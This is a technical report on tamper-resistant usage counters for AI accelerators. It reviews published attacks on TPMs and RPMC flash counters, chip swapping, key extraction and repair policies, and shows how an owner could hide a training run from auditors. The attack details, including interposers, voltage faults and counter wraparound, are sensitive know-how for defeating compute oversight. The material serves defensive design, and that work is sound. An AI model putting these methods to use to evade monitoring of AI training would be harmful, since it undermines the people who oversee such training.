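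A policy that ties the counter to boot measurements gives much less protection than it appears to. Even if the TPM allows an increment only when its registers match the accelerator's approved firmware, the owner can reset the TPM, use another device on the bus to replay the approved measurements, and then raise the counter. This gives the owner an excuse for a missing log entry, although it doesn't itself hide any work.

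Keeping K itself in the TPM and letting boot measurements control its release would be far worse, because the owner could then extract K as Werling and colleagues extracted the disk keys, and use it to forge counts. Deriving K inside the accelerator from its fuses avoids this. An auditor should also be wary of boot measurements signed by the external TPM, because they could misidentify the firmware that produced a count even when the count is correct.

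TPM 2.0 also counts its own resets. Bottomley (2018), in *Documenting the proposal for TPM 2.0 security*, accepted another developer's point that this count can reveal a reset, although it cannot prevent one. An accelerator could read the count through an authenticated session at startup and again before each interval of work. If the count rose between readings, the TPM would have reset while the accelerator was running, and the accelerator could log the reset.

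### Why encryption fails for disk keys but can work for counts

Werling and colleagues argue that encrypting the bus does not stop a reset attack. After the reset, the attacker's software can open a valid encrypted session, replay the measurements through it and request the key. The TPM cannot distinguish that software from the genuine startup firmware. Linux sessions that rely on the TPM's null seed would fail after a reset and so reveal the reset, but in this attack the attacker supplies the copy of Linux and can disable the check.

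They describe this as a gap in the Trusted Computing Group's guidance. The Host Secret in the 2023 guidance seems to close much of the gap, provided the disk key depends on both that secret and the boot measurements. The attacker can replay the measurements from a readable log but cannot restore the extend index without the secret.

A paired counter has the same advantage. The owner can reset the TPM and open a session with it, but cannot pass the accelerator's HMAC checks without K. The accelerator needs a number that survives the reset and proof that the number came from the right chip. It does not rely on the TPM to verify its firmware. So the argument against bus encryption is strong for disk keys that depend only on boot measurements, but much weaker for a counter whose password stays inside the accelerator.

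### Discrete or firmware TPM

Werling and colleagues conclude that a TPM inside the main chip is safer than a discrete one, because it has no exposed wires for an attacker to read, alter or reset. Boone also considers a TPM in the processor's package the most resilient option. birb007 calls any external security component that depends on the processor's state "fundamentally broken by design". In birb007's tests on two AMD systems, the firmware TPM kept all its measurements through the forced sleep, while a discrete TPM lost some. But on the older Intel machine, both kinds lost their measurements.

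The case for discrete TPMs rests on their resistance to attacks on the chip itself. Boone notes that their makers add defences against electrical disturbances, leaks through timing or power use, and physical intrusion. A researcher extracted secrets from an Infineon chip in 2010, but needed acid, an ion-beam machine and fine needles. Firmware TPMs share a processor that may lack such defences. Werling and Seifert helped break AMD's firmware TPM by disturbing its voltage, which defeated even disk encryption with a PIN. Even so, Werling and colleagues later maintained in *Not Discrete Enough* that firmware TPMs offer fewer practical opportunities for attack than discrete ones. According to the Linux kernel documentation, most hardened environments require a discrete TPM.

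Discrete chips can also have software flaws, which are hard for outsiders to find. Quarkslab, a security company, found vulnerabilities in the TPM 2.0 reference code and confirmed that they affected at least some discrete chips. Its test made a chip stop responding. It could not assess most others, partly because the firmware updates it examined were encrypted. If a counter chip froze this way, an accelerator that fails closed would stop, so the owner could not use the fault to do unrecorded work. A flaw that let an attacker change the chip's memory in a controlled way could be more serious.

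Both sides of this dispute have PCs in mind, where the TPM has to protect keys and report which software is running. A contributor to the kernel discussion *Documenting the proposal for TPM 2.0 security* remarked that a processor that can secure a discrete TPM against hardware tampering might as well contain the TPM. That does not follow for an accelerator without rewritable memory, because a firmware TPM would still depend on an outside chip to keep the count, and the owner could attack that chip's bus instead.

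An accelerator's own root of trust can measure the firmware and derive K, while the external chip stores only the count. Resetting the external chip would then erase neither the evidence about the firmware nor the count.

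## Experiments on authenticated counters in flash chips

The Replay Protected Monotonic Counter (RPMC) is the shipped product closest to the proposal for AI accelerators. In PCs that use it, a large processor without suitable memory of its own keeps a counter on a flash chip, and the two chips authenticate their messages with a shared key. *Hello Again*, presented by Werling and colleagues at the CCS security conference in November 2026, reports the first practical security analysis of these counters in PCs. The researchers defeated the protection on one AMD laptop and one Intel laptop with cheap equipment. The AMD attack exploited a flaw in how the processor used the protocol, while the Intel attack relied on a flash chip that leaked a secret key. An accelerator maker can avoid the first flaw with better firmware, but avoiding the second requires a better flash chip.

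### How a flash chip proves its count

Intel's *Serial Flash Hardening Product External Architecture Specification* set out the design in 2013, and JEDEC adopted it as a standard in 2021. The specification assumes an attacker who can desolder the flash, reprogram or replace it, record its traffic and insert hardware that changes messages in transit, much as an accelerator's owner could. Its examples of data worth attacking include a licence stored on the machine.

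The two chips use the counter in four steps:

1. At the factory, the processor writes a 256-bit root key into the flash. The flash stores the key permanently, never reveals it, and sets a 32-bit counter to zero.
2. At each power-up, the processor sends a 32-bit number called the key data. Both chips combine it with the root key to derive a session key.
3. To raise the counter, the processor sends the current count with an HMAC. The flash checks both and adds one.
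4. To read the counter, the processor sends a 96-bit nonce, called a tag, with an HMAC. The flash returns the tag, the count and an HMAC of its own.

The main calculations are:

sessionKey = HMAC(rootKey, keyData)

incrementHMAC = HMAC(sessionKey, header ‖ count)

readReplyHMAC = HMAC(sessionKey, tag ‖ count)

The header contains the command's code and the counter's number, since each flash chip has at least four counters.

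An interposer cannot reuse an old increment command, because the count in the command no longer matches the chip's counter. This also makes retries safer than with a TPM. If an accelerator sends "increment from 40" and receives no reply, it can send the same command again. A flash chip that has already reached 41 will reject the second copy, whereas a TPM would move on to 42.

The flash authenticates its reply to a read but not its reply to an increment, which is only a status code that any device on the wires could forge. The processor therefore has to read the counter to find out whether the increment happened.

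RPMC could cost an accelerator maker very little. Winbond's *Add Multi-layer Authentication to Existing Designs with W25R* advertises RPMC flash as a pin-compatible replacement for ordinary flash, so a board that already has firmware flash might gain a counter without an extra part. The accelerator's circuits would still need to support the protocol and hold the root key. Pairing a flash chip with a mainboard is also hard to undo, and the researchers lost the use of one mainboard when its paired flash failed.

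Intel's *RPMC Support Using eSPI OOB (eRPMC) Architecture Specification* (2025) lets a PC's embedded controller, a small microcontroller on the mainboard, hold the counters instead of the flash chip and answer the same kinds of command. An accelerator board with a management microcontroller could do the same, but the count would then be only as safe as that microcontroller.

### The increment that AMD did not check

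A firmware TPM keeps a count of wrong PIN guesses in flash, and RPMC is meant to stop a thief from restoring an earlier count.

Werling and colleagues recorded the traffic between the processor and the flash on two laptops. The Intel processor read the counter after every increment. The AMD processor did not, and accepted the unauthenticated status code as proof of success. An attacker could exploit this as follows:

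1. The attacker copies the TPM's saved state while the counter stands at 40.
2. After a wrong guess, the processor saves a new state and sends an increment. An interposer blocks the increment and reports success.
3. The attacker restarts the PC and writes the old state back to the flash.
4. The processor reads the counter and receives a genuine, authenticated reply of 40, which matches the old state.

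The attacker needs neither a key nor a faulty flash chip, so the attack should work with any maker's RPMC flash. The researchers also expect it to work on AMD PCs that use Pluton, Microsoft's firmware TPM design, because they saw the same unchecked increments there. The hardware they inserted cost only a few euros, according to *Windows-Sicherheit* (2026), a press release from their university, TU Berlin.

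The owner of an accelerator with this fault could hide a training run even if the accelerator authenticated every read at startup, because the counter chip would correctly return the old count. Only a read after each increment would catch this, because the owner would have restored the log by the next restart.

The researchers demonstrated the attack on Windows Hello, the Windows sign-in system, on a locked and encrypted HP OmniBook 3. Windows Hello accepts PINs as short as four digits. Windows allowed five guesses before it required a restart, and the interposer restored the old TPM state during each restart. An automated setup read the screen and typed the guesses. It found the PIN after 236 guesses in 57 minutes of running time, a rate of 4.14 guesses a minute.

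At that speed, trying all 10,000 four-digit PINs would take 40 hours. Under the lockout that Microsoft documents, which allows one guess every ten minutes in the long run, it would take 69 days. Both figures are worst cases, and the 40 hours is extrapolated from a short test with a PIN that the researchers had chosen. The comparison may understate the effect of the attack, because the OmniBook's TPM restored only one guess every two hours once Windows Hello was set up. At that rate, a search without the attack would take 833 days.

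### The session key that Winbond's flash leaked

The researchers also tested five flash chips outside any computer, two each from Winbond and Macronix and one from GigaDevice. They sent the chips commands while briefly disturbing the supply voltage.

Both Winbond chips leaked their session keys. The chips appear to calculate the key in the same register they use for status replies, and normally clear the register before anyone can read it. A voltage fault can interrupt the clearing, leaving the key in the next status reply. The attack also worked on the flash in a commercially available laptop. Werling and colleagues conclude that the flaw is in Winbond's design and that only new hardware can fully remove it. They estimate that Winbond has more than 25% of the market for this type of flash.

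An interposer that has the session key can give any count a valid HMAC. *New Attack Bypasses TPM Lockout to Crack Windows Hello and BitLocker PINs* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the researchers extracted the key in about a second with their best settings.

A session key should become useless at the next restart, when the processor sends new key data. The Intel laptop sent the same key data at every start, so both chips derived the same session key each time. One successful fault therefore gave the attacker a key that kept working after each restart. Under Intel's 2025 specification, the counter device discards its session keys at each power cycle, but this achieves little if the same key data then recreates them.

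Without the Winbond fault, Intel's shortcut would hardly matter, because each read still has its own tag and an attacker would have to record about 2^48 replies before an old one was likely to be useful. Random key data would be only a partial defence against the leak, because an interposer could repeat the fault after each restart while signalling to the processor that the flash was busy. In the systems the researchers examined, the processor did not stop waiting soon enough to prevent this.

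They used the leaked key on a Framework Laptop 13 to attack BitLocker's startup PIN. BitLocker doesn't limit guesses itself, so each time they restored the state, they got the TPM's full allowance of 32 guesses. They found a six-digit PIN after 236 guesses in 6 minutes and 55 seconds. At that speed, trying all one million PINs would take 20 days, compared with 19 years under the documented lockout.

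In both tests, the researchers removed the flash from the mainboard and connected it through their own circuit. According to The Hacker News, they also changed firmware settings to slow the connection because their circuit could not keep up at full speed. The owner of an accelerator could do the same soldering on a bench. If the accelerator's firmware did not let the owner slow the connection, they would need a faster circuit, but once someone had designed one, others could copy it.

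Hiding a training run would take far less repetition than guessing a PIN. Trying every four-digit PIN could take 2,000 restarts, and trying every six-digit PIN could take 31,250. The owner of an accelerator needs to restore the log only once, after the run.

### Wrong counts with valid HMACs

Macronix's chips did not leak keys or give false counts under the voltage faults. GigaDevice's chip did not leak its key either, but it sometimes returned a count below the true one. The chip had loaded the wrong number and then calculated a correct HMAC for it, so the processor could not detect the error from the reply alone.

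Werling and colleagues consider this a minor fault in PCs because the attacker cannot choose the false count precisely. Suppose an accelerator's counter stands at 100 and its owner restores a log that ends at 40. The owner needs a fault that produces 40, then another that produces 41 after the next increment, and so on for every later interval. To get each number, the interposer could keep sending the chip the same authenticated read request, reporting the chip as busy until the right number appeared.

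An accelerator that reads its counter only once every nine minutes would give the owner fewer replies to falsify than a busy PC would. It should therefore set a short deadline for each read and stop if the reply is late, which would limit the number of attempts. A more precise fault could still succeed.

### Counters that return to zero

The counters from all three makers returned to zero when incremented past 4,294,967,295, the largest 32-bit number. JEDEC's standard for these counters does not specify what should happen at the limit, but its standard for a similar protected counter in eMMC storage requires the chip to refuse further increments.

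The researchers reached the limit in about four weeks on a Winbond chip and about six weeks on the Macronix and GigaDevice chips. Macronix confirmed the behaviour but calculated that reaching the limit would take about 680 years at the minimum interval between updates. That figure matches 2^32 increments at one every five seconds, the shortest interval a chip can advertise under Intel's specification. But the Macronix chip accepted more than 1,000 increments a second in the test, so the interval limits only processors that follow it.

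Macronix's reasoning is sound as long as the session key stays secret, because the owner then cannot send increments and the accelerator would never send enough to push the counter past its limit. But an owner who got the key through the Winbond leak could connect the flash to a cheap microcontroller, drive the counter past its limit and stop at any number that matched an old log. This would take about four weeks at the speed the researchers measured. The chip itself would then hold the false count, and an inspector would find no interposer on the board. No one has demonstrated the two faults together on a usage log, but each step uses something the researchers showed separately.

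An owner who plans ahead can block the increments more quickly than they can make the counter wrap around. Wraparound would be more useful for erasing work that the accelerator had already counted.

The same test is encouraging about range, because a counter that starts at zero and wraps around has accepted about 4.3 billion increments, compared with a published range of 300,000 to 1.4 million for a TPM counter. Flash cells wear out, and Intel assumes a limit of 100,000 erase cycles, so the makers must spread each counter over many cells. An accelerator that incremented such a counter once per second for five years would use less than 4% of its range.

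The experiments did not test endurance, and results from a few chips in a laboratory are not an endurance rating for use on a hot accelerator board. A manufacturer might also guarantee the counter only at its advertised interval. Even at five seconds, though, the accelerator could record its work about 100 times more often than at the cautious nine-minute interval for a TPM.

### PCs that had no counter in their flash

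Werling and colleagues also tried the simplest rollback on nine PCs. They copied the flash with a programmer, changed the TPM's state, wrote the old copy back and restarted the machine.

| Processor | RPMC in the flash | PCs tested | Result of restoring an old copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | Yes | 2 | Both detected it |
| Intel | No | 3 | All detected it |
| AMD | Yes | 2 | Both detected it |
| AMD | No | 2 | Both accepted it |

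The Intel PCs without RPMC seem to use a timer-based counter in Intel's security processor. The two AMD desktops, one of them a 2024 model, apparently had nothing equivalent. The researchers are cautious about extending this result to all AMD PCs. They had first concluded that AMD had its own protection, then discovered that a laptop they had classed as lacking RPMC did use it, under another name.

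These results are evidence both for and against external counters. On Intel PCs, moving the counter to the flash exposed it to attacks on the wires and the flash chip, so the researchers recommend that Intel return to its internal method. On AMD PCs, the external counter was the only protection they found. Even though AMD used it carelessly, an attacker had to build an interposer, whereas attacking the desktops without it took only a flash programmer. An accelerator without rewritable memory is more like the AMD PCs, unless its maker adds a counter that stays powered when the accelerator is off.

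The PCs that detected the old copy discarded the TPM's state and started with an empty TPM. This is reasonable on a PC, because a thief gains nothing from a TPM that has lost its keys, but an accelerator that did the same with its usage record would let its owner erase the record by restoring an old copy.

Nobody tested an Intel PC with RPMC flash from Macronix or GigaDevice. Such a machine would check its increments and would not have the Winbond leak, so it might have resisted both successful attacks on RPMC. But buyers can seldom find out which flash a PC contains. A regulator that relied on these counters would need accelerator makers to declare the exact part on each board.

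### What the makers have done

| Organisation | Fault | Response |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | Unchecked increments | Confirmed the fault; plans firmware updates for most affected chips |
| Winbond | Leaked session key | Evaluating it, perhaps with a hardware revision; no commitment or date |
| Intel | Constant key data | Considers it a weakness, not a vulnerability; attributes the attack to another company's flash |
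| Microsoft | PIN guessing | Rated the Windows Hello attack moderate; will recommend PINs of at least six digits |
| JEDEC | Wraparound | Passed the researchers' suggestions to the committee responsible |
| Macronix | Wraparound | Confirmed it but closed the case as impractical |
| GigaDevice | Wrong counts | Received the details it needs to reproduce the fault; no fix yet |

AMD learned of the fault in February 2026 and confirmed it publicly on 17 November. It plans to release updates for different processor families between November 2026 and February 2027. 快科技's *Windows BitLocker加密被破！原本破解要19年* (2026), a Chinese technology report, lists the fault as CVE-2026-43613, with a severity score of 5.1 out of 10. On 26 November, TU Berlin still described the updates only as announced and mentioned no completed fix from any of the other companies.

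AMD's updates can make the processor read the counter after each increment. They also have to stop an attacker from reinstalling the old firmware, and the researchers suggest using fuses for this. Checking increments cannot help the two desktops, because they have no RPMC counter. The researchers told AMD about those machines only in November.

Winbond first heard in January 2025 that its chips were vulnerable to voltage faults, and in April 2026 that the faults exposed session keys. Even if it redesigns the chip, the flash already on boards will remain vulnerable. An accelerator maker with vulnerable chips on its boards would have to replace each one and pair the new chip, so it needs to test candidate chips before production.

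Intel at first rejected the report about its constant key data, then reopened the case in September 2026. Werling and colleagues accept Intel's view that the constant data is not exploitable by itself, but point out that it makes a single leak permanent.

Microsoft's response protects the PIN but does not prevent the rollback. The attack on Windows Hello would take up to 168 days with a six-digit PIN, instead of 40 hours. A usage counter has no equivalent remedy, because its owner can restore an old log in minutes without guessing anything.

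### Which faults a TPM session would avoid

The faults arose in three places, and a TPM 2.0 session would help with some of them.

| Fault | Origin | Would a TPM session avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| AMD did not check increments | Use of the protocol | Yes, if the accelerator checks the reply's HMAC |
| Intel repeated its key data | Use of the protocol | Yes, if the accelerator's nonces are random |
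| Winbond's flash leaked its session key | Chip implementation | No |
| GigaDevice's flash gave wrong counts valid HMACs | Chip implementation | No |
| The counters wrapped to zero | Gap in the specification | The TPM's 64-bit counter makes the limit unreachable in practice |

AMD's mistake was easy to make because an RPMC flash chip confirms an increment without an HMAC. A TPM's reply to an increment includes an HMAC, so an interposer that blocked the command could not forge the confirmation. The accelerator still has to check the HMAC, which the startup program tboot failed to do.

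A TPM session mixes a nonce from each chip into its key, whereas RPMC takes its key data from the processor alone. If the accelerator's nonce is random, a leaked session key is useless once the session ends.

Neither protocol can protect a key that the chip leaks. A fault that exposed the counter's password, K, inside a TPM would let an interposer forge every later reply, whatever nonces the accelerator sent. A fault that made the TPM load the wrong count would produce a false reading with a valid HMAC. A discrete TPM may be harder to disturb than flash, but that advantage comes from the chip and its testing rather than the protocol, so a secure element or a better flash chip could offer it too.

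The researchers have published their interposer designs, firmware and scripts. An accelerator maker could use them to test a candidate RPMC chip before committing to it, but a chip that passed might still be vulnerable to electromagnetic pulses, lasers or measurements of its power use, none of which the researchers tried.

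## Swapping the counter chip or extracting its key

An owner who cannot forge the counter chip's messages can try to make a different device answer instead. The replacement might be a fresh chip, a chip from another board, a genuine chip at the far end of a relay, or a device that imitates the original using its extracted key. A pairing secret that differs on every board defeats all of these except the device with the extracted key. The accelerator cannot detect a good imitation from its messages, so protection against it depends on how much each extraction costs and how many boards one extracted key works on.

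### Four ways to change the chip that answers

A cheating owner can replace the counter chip with a new one whose count is low enough to match an old copy of the log. Suppose an accelerator's log and counter both stand at 500, and the owner has kept a copy of the log from when it had 40 entries. The owner could restore that copy and install a new TPM of the same model, with its counter raised to 40. The new TPM is genuine and its count is authentic, but it lacks K, the password that the factory gave to both the accelerator and the original TPM. The accelerator must check that each reply's HMAC depends on K, and it must refuse to set up a new counter once the factory has marked the accelerator as paired.

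A chip from another board is harder to detect, because the factory has paired that chip too. If the manufacturer used the same K for a whole product line, a chip from a little-used board would pass every check on a heavily used one. Each board therefore needs its own K. The accelerator can also compare the TPM's public key with the one recorded at pairing, in case the factory gives two boards the same K by mistake.

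Parno described the relay in *Bootstrapping Trust in a "Trusted" Platform* (2008) and called it the cuckoo attack. In his example, malicious software on a user's computer forwards the user's questions to a TPM in a machine that the attacker controls. The answers are genuine, so the user trusts the infected computer. An accelerator's owner could likewise connect the board to a genuine TPM in another rack or another country. The check on K defeats this unless the distant TPM is the accelerator's own, unsoldered and moved. Even then the owner gains nothing, because the count still rises with use.

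Timing the replies would be a poor substitute for K. A TPM takes about 10 ms or more to increment a counter, while a signal in optical fibre can travel 100 km and back in 1 ms. The delay added by a relay within one city would be too small to distinguish from the normal variation in reply times.

When the auditor asks a busy accelerator's TPM for a signed count, the owner could also relay the request to an idle accelerator's TPM. To prevent this, the auditor should ask the accelerator to read its own counter and sign the result together with the auditor's random number. The auditor also needs the manufacturer's list of accelerator keys, because otherwise the owner could forward the request to the idle accelerator itself.

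A device that holds K can answer any request as the original chip would, with whatever count the owner chooses. The accelerator can reject a count that disagrees with its log, but the owner will choose one that agrees. An auditor who kept an earlier reading can detect a count that has fallen below it, which limits the owner to hiding work done since that reading. Any other evidence has to come from inspecting the board or from records kept outside it.

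### What a maker's certificate proves

A certificate proves who made a chip, but not which board it belongs on. According to STMicroelectronics' *ST33KTPM-IDevID*, generic versions of that TPM carry certificates signed by the company's own certificate authority. A new chip from a distributor would therefore pass a check of the certificate alone.

On request, STMicroelectronics can set up a separate certification authority for one customer's chips. An accelerator maker could use this to exclude chips bought on the open market. However, a certificate check would still accept a chip taken from any of that maker's other boards, and an owner with thousands of accelerators has many such chips. Detecting that swap requires pairing each chip with its accelerator.

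### Evidence from PA-Boot

*PA-Boot* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) presents a protocol that detects replaced processors and interposers when a multiprocessor computer starts. One processor starts the machine and has to decide whether to trust the others. On an accelerator board, the accelerator would take the role of the starting processor and test the counter chip.

The two processors authenticate each other as follows:

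1. Each checks the manufacturer's root certificate against a hash in its permanent startup memory, then uses that certificate to check the other processor's certificate.
2. The processor under test encrypts a random number so that only the starting processor can read it.
3. The starting processor returns that number, a random number of its own and a hash of a temporary public key, all encrypted to the other processor. It sends the temporary key alongside.
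4. The processor under test returns the second number with a hash of its own temporary key.
5. Both use the temporary keys to compute a session key, which protects their later messages.

If any check fails, startup halts. Zhang and colleagues spent about eight person-months proving 306 lemmas and theorems about the protocol in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. In their model, authentication succeeds only if the second processor and the certificates are genuine and nobody has tampered with the exchange.

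They also wrote the protocol in C and tested it against six attacks: a replaced processor, changes to each of the three messages, and changes to two certificates. It detected all six. It added just under 5% to the number of instructions executed while starting Linux, which they estimate at about 15 ms per processor on a 1.5 GHz chip. An accelerator could easily tolerate that delay at startup.

These tests ran on a simulator. The researchers represented the replaced processor by changing a private key, the interposer by adding a third simulated processor, and the wires by using a shared area of memory. They compared the C code with the proved model by hand, so they could have missed a programming error. The results strongly support the logic of the checks but are weak evidence of how real chips behave in bench tests.

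The proof also rests on assumptions that an accelerator's owner might break:

- The starting processor is trustworthy.
- The attacker cannot learn either processor's private key or change its permanent startup code.
- The cryptographic circuits work correctly.
- The chip makers, the board maker and the company that assembles the device are honest.

Zhang and colleagues exclude side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from a chip's timing, power use or emissions. They also exclude deliberate faults in the startup memory and the use of electron microscopes to read secrets. Their attacker intercepts a machine on its way to the customer or tampers with it in the field. An accelerator's owner has the same physical access and far more time, so the excluded attacks include much of what a well-funded owner would try.

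PA-Boot also appears unable to detect a genuine processor moved from another machine. Each processor permanently stores a hash of the manufacturer's root certificate, but the certificates of individual processors sit in rewritable memory. An owner could therefore copy the moved processor's certificate along with it. The certificate would be valid, and the processor would hold the matching private key. An accelerator could detect such a swap by storing a hash of its own counter chip's public key in fuses, so that it would accept only that chip rather than any genuine chip from the same manufacturer.

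Zhang and colleagues expect PA-Boot to work for other chips on a board but leave this to future work. A standard TPM does not run PA-Boot, so a designer would need a programmable secure element or a similar protocol such as SPDM. The Trusted Computing Group's data-centre draft prefers SPDM. When *PA-Boot* appeared, SPDM had been less thoroughly formally verified. An earlier team had verified version 1.2 in four separate models but had not checked for attacks that combine parts of the protocol.

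### Keys extracted from certified chips

PA-Boot and pairing both depend on the counter chip keeping its key secret. Researchers have defeated this protection on several products sold to keep keys secret, some of them certified. *TPM-FAIL* (Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues, 2020) measured how long TPMs took to produce signatures. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) measured the electromagnetic emissions of an Infineon security chip. Hériveaux, of the hardware-wallet company Ledger, used lasers to disturb two Microchip secure elements in work published in 2020 and 2021.

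| Work | Target | Access needed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moghimi and colleagues | Intel firmware TPM | Timing of the TPM's signatures | Signing key after about 1,300 observations, in under two minutes |
| Moghimi and colleagues | STMicroelectronics discrete TPM, certified at EAL4+ | Timing of the TPM's signatures | Signing key after fewer than 40,000 observations |
| Moghimi and colleagues | VPN server that signs with a TPM | Network connection only | Server's key after 45,000 timed connections |
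| Roche | YubiKey 5 security key with an Infineon chip | Opened device and a few minutes of measurements | Signing key |
| Hériveaux | Microchip ATECC508A, then ATECC608A | Opened chip and a laser laboratory | Contents of a protected data slot |

The laser results are the most worrying for a paired counter because K is a stored secret, like the contents of those data slots. Microchip replaced the ATECC508A with the ATECC608A, which Hériveaux then broke with two laser pulses; the ATECC508A had needed one. Microchip has since replaced the ATECC608A too.

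The attacks on signing keys would not reveal K, because an HMAC does not use the elliptic-curve arithmetic that leaked. But they would let an owner forge signed counter readings for an auditor, or impersonate the counter chip to an accelerator that identifies it by a signature instead of a shared secret.

Certification did not prevent these leaks. Roche found that the flaw in Infineon's software had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 certification evaluations. Moghimi and colleagues conclude that even certified devices need more scrutiny. A certificate is still a reason to prefer one chip over another, but a regulator should not treat it as proof that the key will stay secret for an accelerator's whole life.

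STMicroelectronics fixed the flaw that Moghimi and colleagues found. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2019-16863* lists only ST33TPHF2ESPI devices from before 12 September 2019 as affected. For chips already in use, STMicroelectronics' *ST33TPHF2ESPI, ST33TPHF20SPI, ST33TPHF2EI2C and ST33TPHF20I2C TPM 2.0 security recommendations* lists firmware versions with the fix. YubiKeys with firmware 5.7 or later avoid the flaw that Roche found, but owners of older keys cannot update them.

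The counter chip and the accelerator both hold the secret K, so an owner can attack whichever is weaker. If someone can read K from the accelerator's fuses, even an excellent TPM cannot protect it.

### VRT0010 and VRT0011

In August 2026, the Trusted Computing Group disclosed two flaws in its TPM reference code. Both weaken the evidence that a message came from a particular TPM, though neither lets an attacker directly extract a key the TPM generated for itself.

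The flaw described earlier, which the Trusted Computing Group calls VRT0010, lets an attacker obtain a credential for a false TPM key. According to the group's *TPM 2.0 Improper Object Slot Reuse* (2026), the code did not erase a key's details before reusing the memory that held them, so the TPM could vouch for a key held outside it.

Whoever issues credentials for TPM keys can block this even on a TPM without the fix. Two fields in the TPM's statement about a key are identical only when the key is external, so the issuer can compare them and reject the key if they match. The issuer must also replace the traditional enrolment procedure with a newer one.

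VRT0011 is a timing leak in RSA decryption. The Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 RSA OAEP Timing Side-Channel Vulnerability* (2026) warns that an attacker could decrypt messages meant for the TPM, including imported keys and the random salt that protects some sessions. An interposer that recovered the salt could take over a session that relies on it. A session bound to a long, random K would still be safe, because the attacker would not know K.

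A usage counter is vulnerable when somebody sends K to a TPM. If a technician pairs a new TPM on the owner's premises and protects K with an RSA-encrypted salt, the owner could record the exchange, decrypt it later, and then have K for as long as that pairing lasted. The Trusted Computing Group recommends elliptic-curve endorsement keys over RSA ones, and an accelerator maker should follow that advice for pairing. The group's *Extended VRT0010-11 Guidance* (2026) notes that PC TPMs have had to support elliptic curves since 2015.

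If RSA can't be avoided, the group suggests setting a short deadline for the TPM's answer. The attack needs roughly one decryption attempt per bit, so if the TPM takes 100 ms per attempt, 100 seconds is too short to recover even half of a 2,048-bit message. STMicroelectronics' *Applicability of security vulnerability TCG VRT0011 on STSAFE-TPM products* (2026) gives an average attack time of about two hours for the company's chips. A deadline protects only live exchanges, because the owner can work on a recorded one for as long as it takes.

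The Trusted Computing Group has published corrections for five versions of the library, but each chip maker must add them to its own firmware. CERT Coordination Center's *TCG TPM 2.0 reference code found vulnerable to information leakage* (2026) listed the status of 37 vendors on 12 August. The table combines that list with more detailed statements from STMicroelectronics, including *Inapplicability statement of TCGVRT0010 for STSAFE-TPM products* (2026).

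| Vendor | VRT0010 | VRT0011 |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | Affected | Affected |
| Intel | Affected | Affected |
| STMicroelectronics | No TPM affected | Eight part numbers have only a workaround, two have a firmware fix, and five newer ones are unaffected |
| Infineon, Nuvoton, SEALSQ, NVIDIA | Unknown | Unknown |

"Unknown" means that the vendor had given no status, so a board designer has to ask. The ST33TPHF2ESPI, which received a fix after *TPM-FAIL*, is among the eight parts with only a workaround for the new leak. The sources also differ on which versions VRT0010 affects. The Trusted Computing Group lists version 184 of the library as the last affected, while STMicroelectronics refers to all revisions "up to 185". Anyone buying a chip built to version 185 would need to ask its maker whether it is affected.

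A machine's owner may be able to undo a patch by reinstalling older firmware. The Trusted Computing Group warns that some TPMs may accept older versions, and advises administrators to keep checking a TPM's firmware instead of trusting it indefinitely after a single update. Since version 184 of the TPM library specification, a TPM can offer a key that changes when its firmware does. An accelerator could use this key to confirm that the patch is installed. It should not also use the key as the TPM's permanent identity, because a legitimate update would then look like a swapped chip.

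### Why one extracted key matters more here

On a PC, an attacker who extracts a TPM's key usually has to steal or borrow the machine first, and the victim can respond by changing keys. An accelerator's owner already has the board, benefits from the extraction and has no reason to report it. The extraction can even destroy the original chip, because the owner can replace it with an imitation that uses the extracted key. The owner can then present any count for that board until the manufacturer pairs the board with a new secret.

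The number of boards that share a key matters as much as the strength of the chip. Suppose one laboratory bench takes a day to extract a key. It could extract a key shared by 10,000 boards in that day, but would need about 27 years if each board had its own key. With 100 benches, extracting the separate keys would take 100 days. A large training run can need thousands of accelerators, so separate keys could make hiding the run very expensive even if the owner can break any single chip.

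A manufacturer can unintentionally create a shared key by calculating each board's K from one master secret and the serial number. Anyone who obtains the master secret can then calculate every board's K. A random K for each board avoids this, provided the factory does not keep an unprotected list of the keys.

Software attacks weaken the protection that comes from giving each chip its own key. A laser bench handles one chip at a time, but 10,000 servers could simultaneously run timing attacks on their own TPMs. An accelerator maker should therefore treat a moderate flaw that software can exploit as more urgent than a severe one that needs a laboratory for every chip. Putting the counter on the accelerator's own board helps, because the owner must then wire into each board to send commands to the counter.

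### Repair and re-pairing

With strict pairing, the failure of a cheap chip can mean replacing an expensive board. While Werling and colleagues were researching RPMC, a faulty supply voltage destroyed the flash chip on a Framework laptop mainboard. Normally they would have soldered in a new one, but they did not know the old chip's root key, and the Intel processor would not accept a chip with a different key. Framework, which is known for repairable laptops, offered only to replace the whole board.

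The researchers call this anecdotal. They could not tell whether Framework's repair centres lacked the soldering skills or whether the firmware had no way to pair a new chip. Either way, if 0.1% of counter chips failed each year, an owner of 100,000 accelerators would lose 100 boards a year. Owners would press for a repair service, which would have to replace a counter without resetting the count.

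No one can read the last count from a dead chip, and the owner may have damaged it for that reason. The log gives only a minimum count, because the owner could supply an old copy. The safe assumption is that the accelerator worked continuously since its last confirmed report. If that report came sixty days before the failure with a count of 20,000, and each increment covers nine minutes, the accelerator could have worked for 9,600 more intervals, so the new count should start at 29,600.

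Under this rule, an owner cannot hide work by breaking the chip. An honest owner who used the accelerator half the time would lose 30 days of credit, but daily reports would cut the loss to a day at most. To apply the carried-over number, the accelerator could add the new TPM's reading to a starting value signed by the manufacturer. This avoids raising the new TPM's counter to 29,600, which would use about a tenth of a 300,000-write life. The signed value should include the pairing number in the accelerator's fuses, so that the owner cannot reuse a value from an earlier pairing.

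An owner could also falsely report a failure, obtain the manufacturer's order to pair a new chip, and save it. The owner could then use the old chip for another year before applying the order to bring the count back to 29,600. To prevent this, the accelerator should stop work, generate a random number and accept only an order that contains it. A restart would erase the number and make the order useless. The order should also specify the accelerator and the new TPM's public key.

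| Repair policy | Cost to an honest owner | Opening for a count reset |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole board | High | Low, if the manufacturer takes back the old board |
| Re-pair at the manufacturer's workshop | Shipping and lost time | Low, if staff and equipment are trustworthy |
| Re-pair on site with an order from the manufacturer | Low | Moderate, because the owner can watch the exchange |
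| Re-pair with a tool that works offline | Lowest | High, because one stolen tool could reset many boards |

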